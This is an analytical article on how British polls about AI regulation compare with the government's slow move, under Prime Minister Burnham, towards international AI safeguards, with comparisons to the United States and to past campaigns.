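People who want better AI may also want slower AI, and fixing the errors might itself take time. In the reported questions, slower development or adoption appeared only as a drawback of something else, such as regulation or protecting jobs. Respondents had little opportunity to ask for a slowdown directly, so the lack of such requests is weak evidence that they don't want one. Two-thirds still chose close regulation when it meant slower development.

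The three readings can come from the same opinions. Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot every week, has caught it making up references, distrusts the company behind it and wants a law against superintelligence. She could tell one pollster that AI needs strict limits, another that she doesn't trust its answers, and a third that she'll keep using it. ControlAI would respond with a ban, the Tony Blair Institute with reassurance, and Simperl with a better chatbot. A pollster would have to make her choose between them to find out which she wants most.

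### What the government did

Until autumn 2026 the government's main answer to calls for regulation was its plan for growth. A Liberal Democrat peer complained in the Lords that there was neither a consultation nor a draft law 18 months after Labour promised binding regulation (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in December 2025 that the minister responsible would legislate where necessary but had not committed to an AI bill. In January 2026, when the Lords debated the proposed moratorium on superintelligence, a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by leading the world in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

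An MP later asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" The minister answered that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan, according to Westminster Brief. Westminster Brief also records that another minister told the Lords about a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill on 16 July 2026. The government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier systems.

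That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risk. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham had told the United Nations in September that international cooperation on AI would be "at the heart" of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, as LBC reported alongside its own poll.

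Burnham went further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: humans should keep control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve good purposes. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

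He hopes to reach the agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. International principles are to come before any British AI bill, and Business Quarter notes that the government has set no timetable for the bill.

| What respondents supported | Support | Government position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A law requiring proof of safety before release (Perrigo) | 87% | No timetable for an AI bill |
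| Making the institute a regulator (Perrigo) | 74% | The institute offers companies independent evaluations |
| More regulation of AI (LBC) | 69% | International principles first |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI (Perrigo) | 60% | Opposed to Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence |
| Pausing or stopping the most powerful systems (LBC) | 55% | Neither is among the four principles |

Burnham has therefore moved further towards public opinion on oversight than on pace. Independent checking resembles the testing that most people support, but most of ControlAI's respondents wanted the law to require testing. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help. The polls are of little use in judging his decision to put an international agreement first, because hardly any pollster has asked whether Britain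 should wait for one.

### Whose advice Burnham credited

In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told the committee that he intervened because of the AI Security Institute, AI companies and other leaders, and he did not list public opinion among his reasons. Some people in the companies had told him that intervention was needed. He also cited cyber-attacks, saying that more AI-assisted attacks had reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, noted that a report his own committee had published two weeks earlier set out many of the same principles.

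This account is inconclusive, because a prime minister who had followed the polls would probably still prefer to cite scientists, since that sounds more responsible. Burnham also told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He may have meant its importance to voters, or only to ministers and the press.

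The timing is better evidence of why the government changed its position. Most British adults supported strict rules on advanced AI by January 2025, but the government didn't call for common safeguards until 22 months later. Public worry grew fairly gradually over that period, while the industry's warnings, the security breaches and the institute's letter all came in the last few months. Those events are therefore more likely than public opinion to have caused the change.

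### The American comparison

Americans and Britons have similar views on the pace of AI, but President Trump has rejected the kind of safeguards Burnham proposes. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

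The two governments took different positions despite similar public opinion. One likely reason is that the leading AI companies are mostly American, so a slowdown would cost the United States more. Trump also regards winning the AI race with China as a national priority. The governments differ less on pace itself, since neither has made companies slow down. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in both countries have introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

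Trump's position on AI is unpopular, but his opponents have gained little from it. The Los Angeles Times reports that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats, and a similar share of Republicans, thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. A president has less reason to change course when voters who dislike his policy do not expect the other party to do better.

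### When governments follow opinion

Political scientists often say that whether governments follow public opinion depends on how much the issue matters to voters, competition between parties and the influence of organised interests. All three help explain why British majorities for stricter AI rules had so little visible effect before autumn 2026.

Salience matters because a government risks little by ignoring a view that few people will vote on. The number of people who write to their MPs is a rough measure of it. lgonza compares ControlAI with the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005. The Big Ask persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent about 10,000 emails by spring 2026. The comparison is imperfect because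 a coalition of over 100 organisations backed the climate campaign, and concern about AI has probably become more salient since spring 2026.

A campaign for a referendum on European Union membership, another of lgonza's comparisons, shows why party competition matters. When it began in March 2011, 61% of the public supported a referendum, almost the same share as later supported ControlAI's ban. But the issue divided the governing party. That October, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum, and Britain held one in 2016. Superintelligence has not divided the parties in this way. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians all signed the September letter to Burnham. Cross-party support makes a campaign look respectable, but it also makes it hard for any party to win votes from another on the issue.

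The AI industry and its supporters had far better access to ministers than the campaigners did. Using official records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counts 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At DSIT, the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its AI company DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry.

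The post acknowledges that these counts measure access, not influence. Many of the meetings may have been about data centres or software for public services rather than frontier models. ControlAI also chose to focus on backbenchers. Still, ministers heard from companies about five times a week at DSIT, and from the public mainly through occasional polls.

By November 2026 some of those companies were asking for intervention, and Burnham set out his principles only then. This fits the view that the government responded more to the industry and its own experts than to the public, but does not prove it, because the issue was also becoming more important to the public at the time. A clearer test would come if the companies withdrew their support for safeguards while public opinion stayed the same.

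The Tony Blair Institute's influence is even harder to detect. Ministers were already promoting AI for growth when the institute advised them to build public trust, so the same policy would probably have continued without its poll. The evidence is a little clearer for ControlAI, whose poll publicised a campaign that has since put a bill before Parliament, but the government still opposes the ban that 60% of respondents supported.
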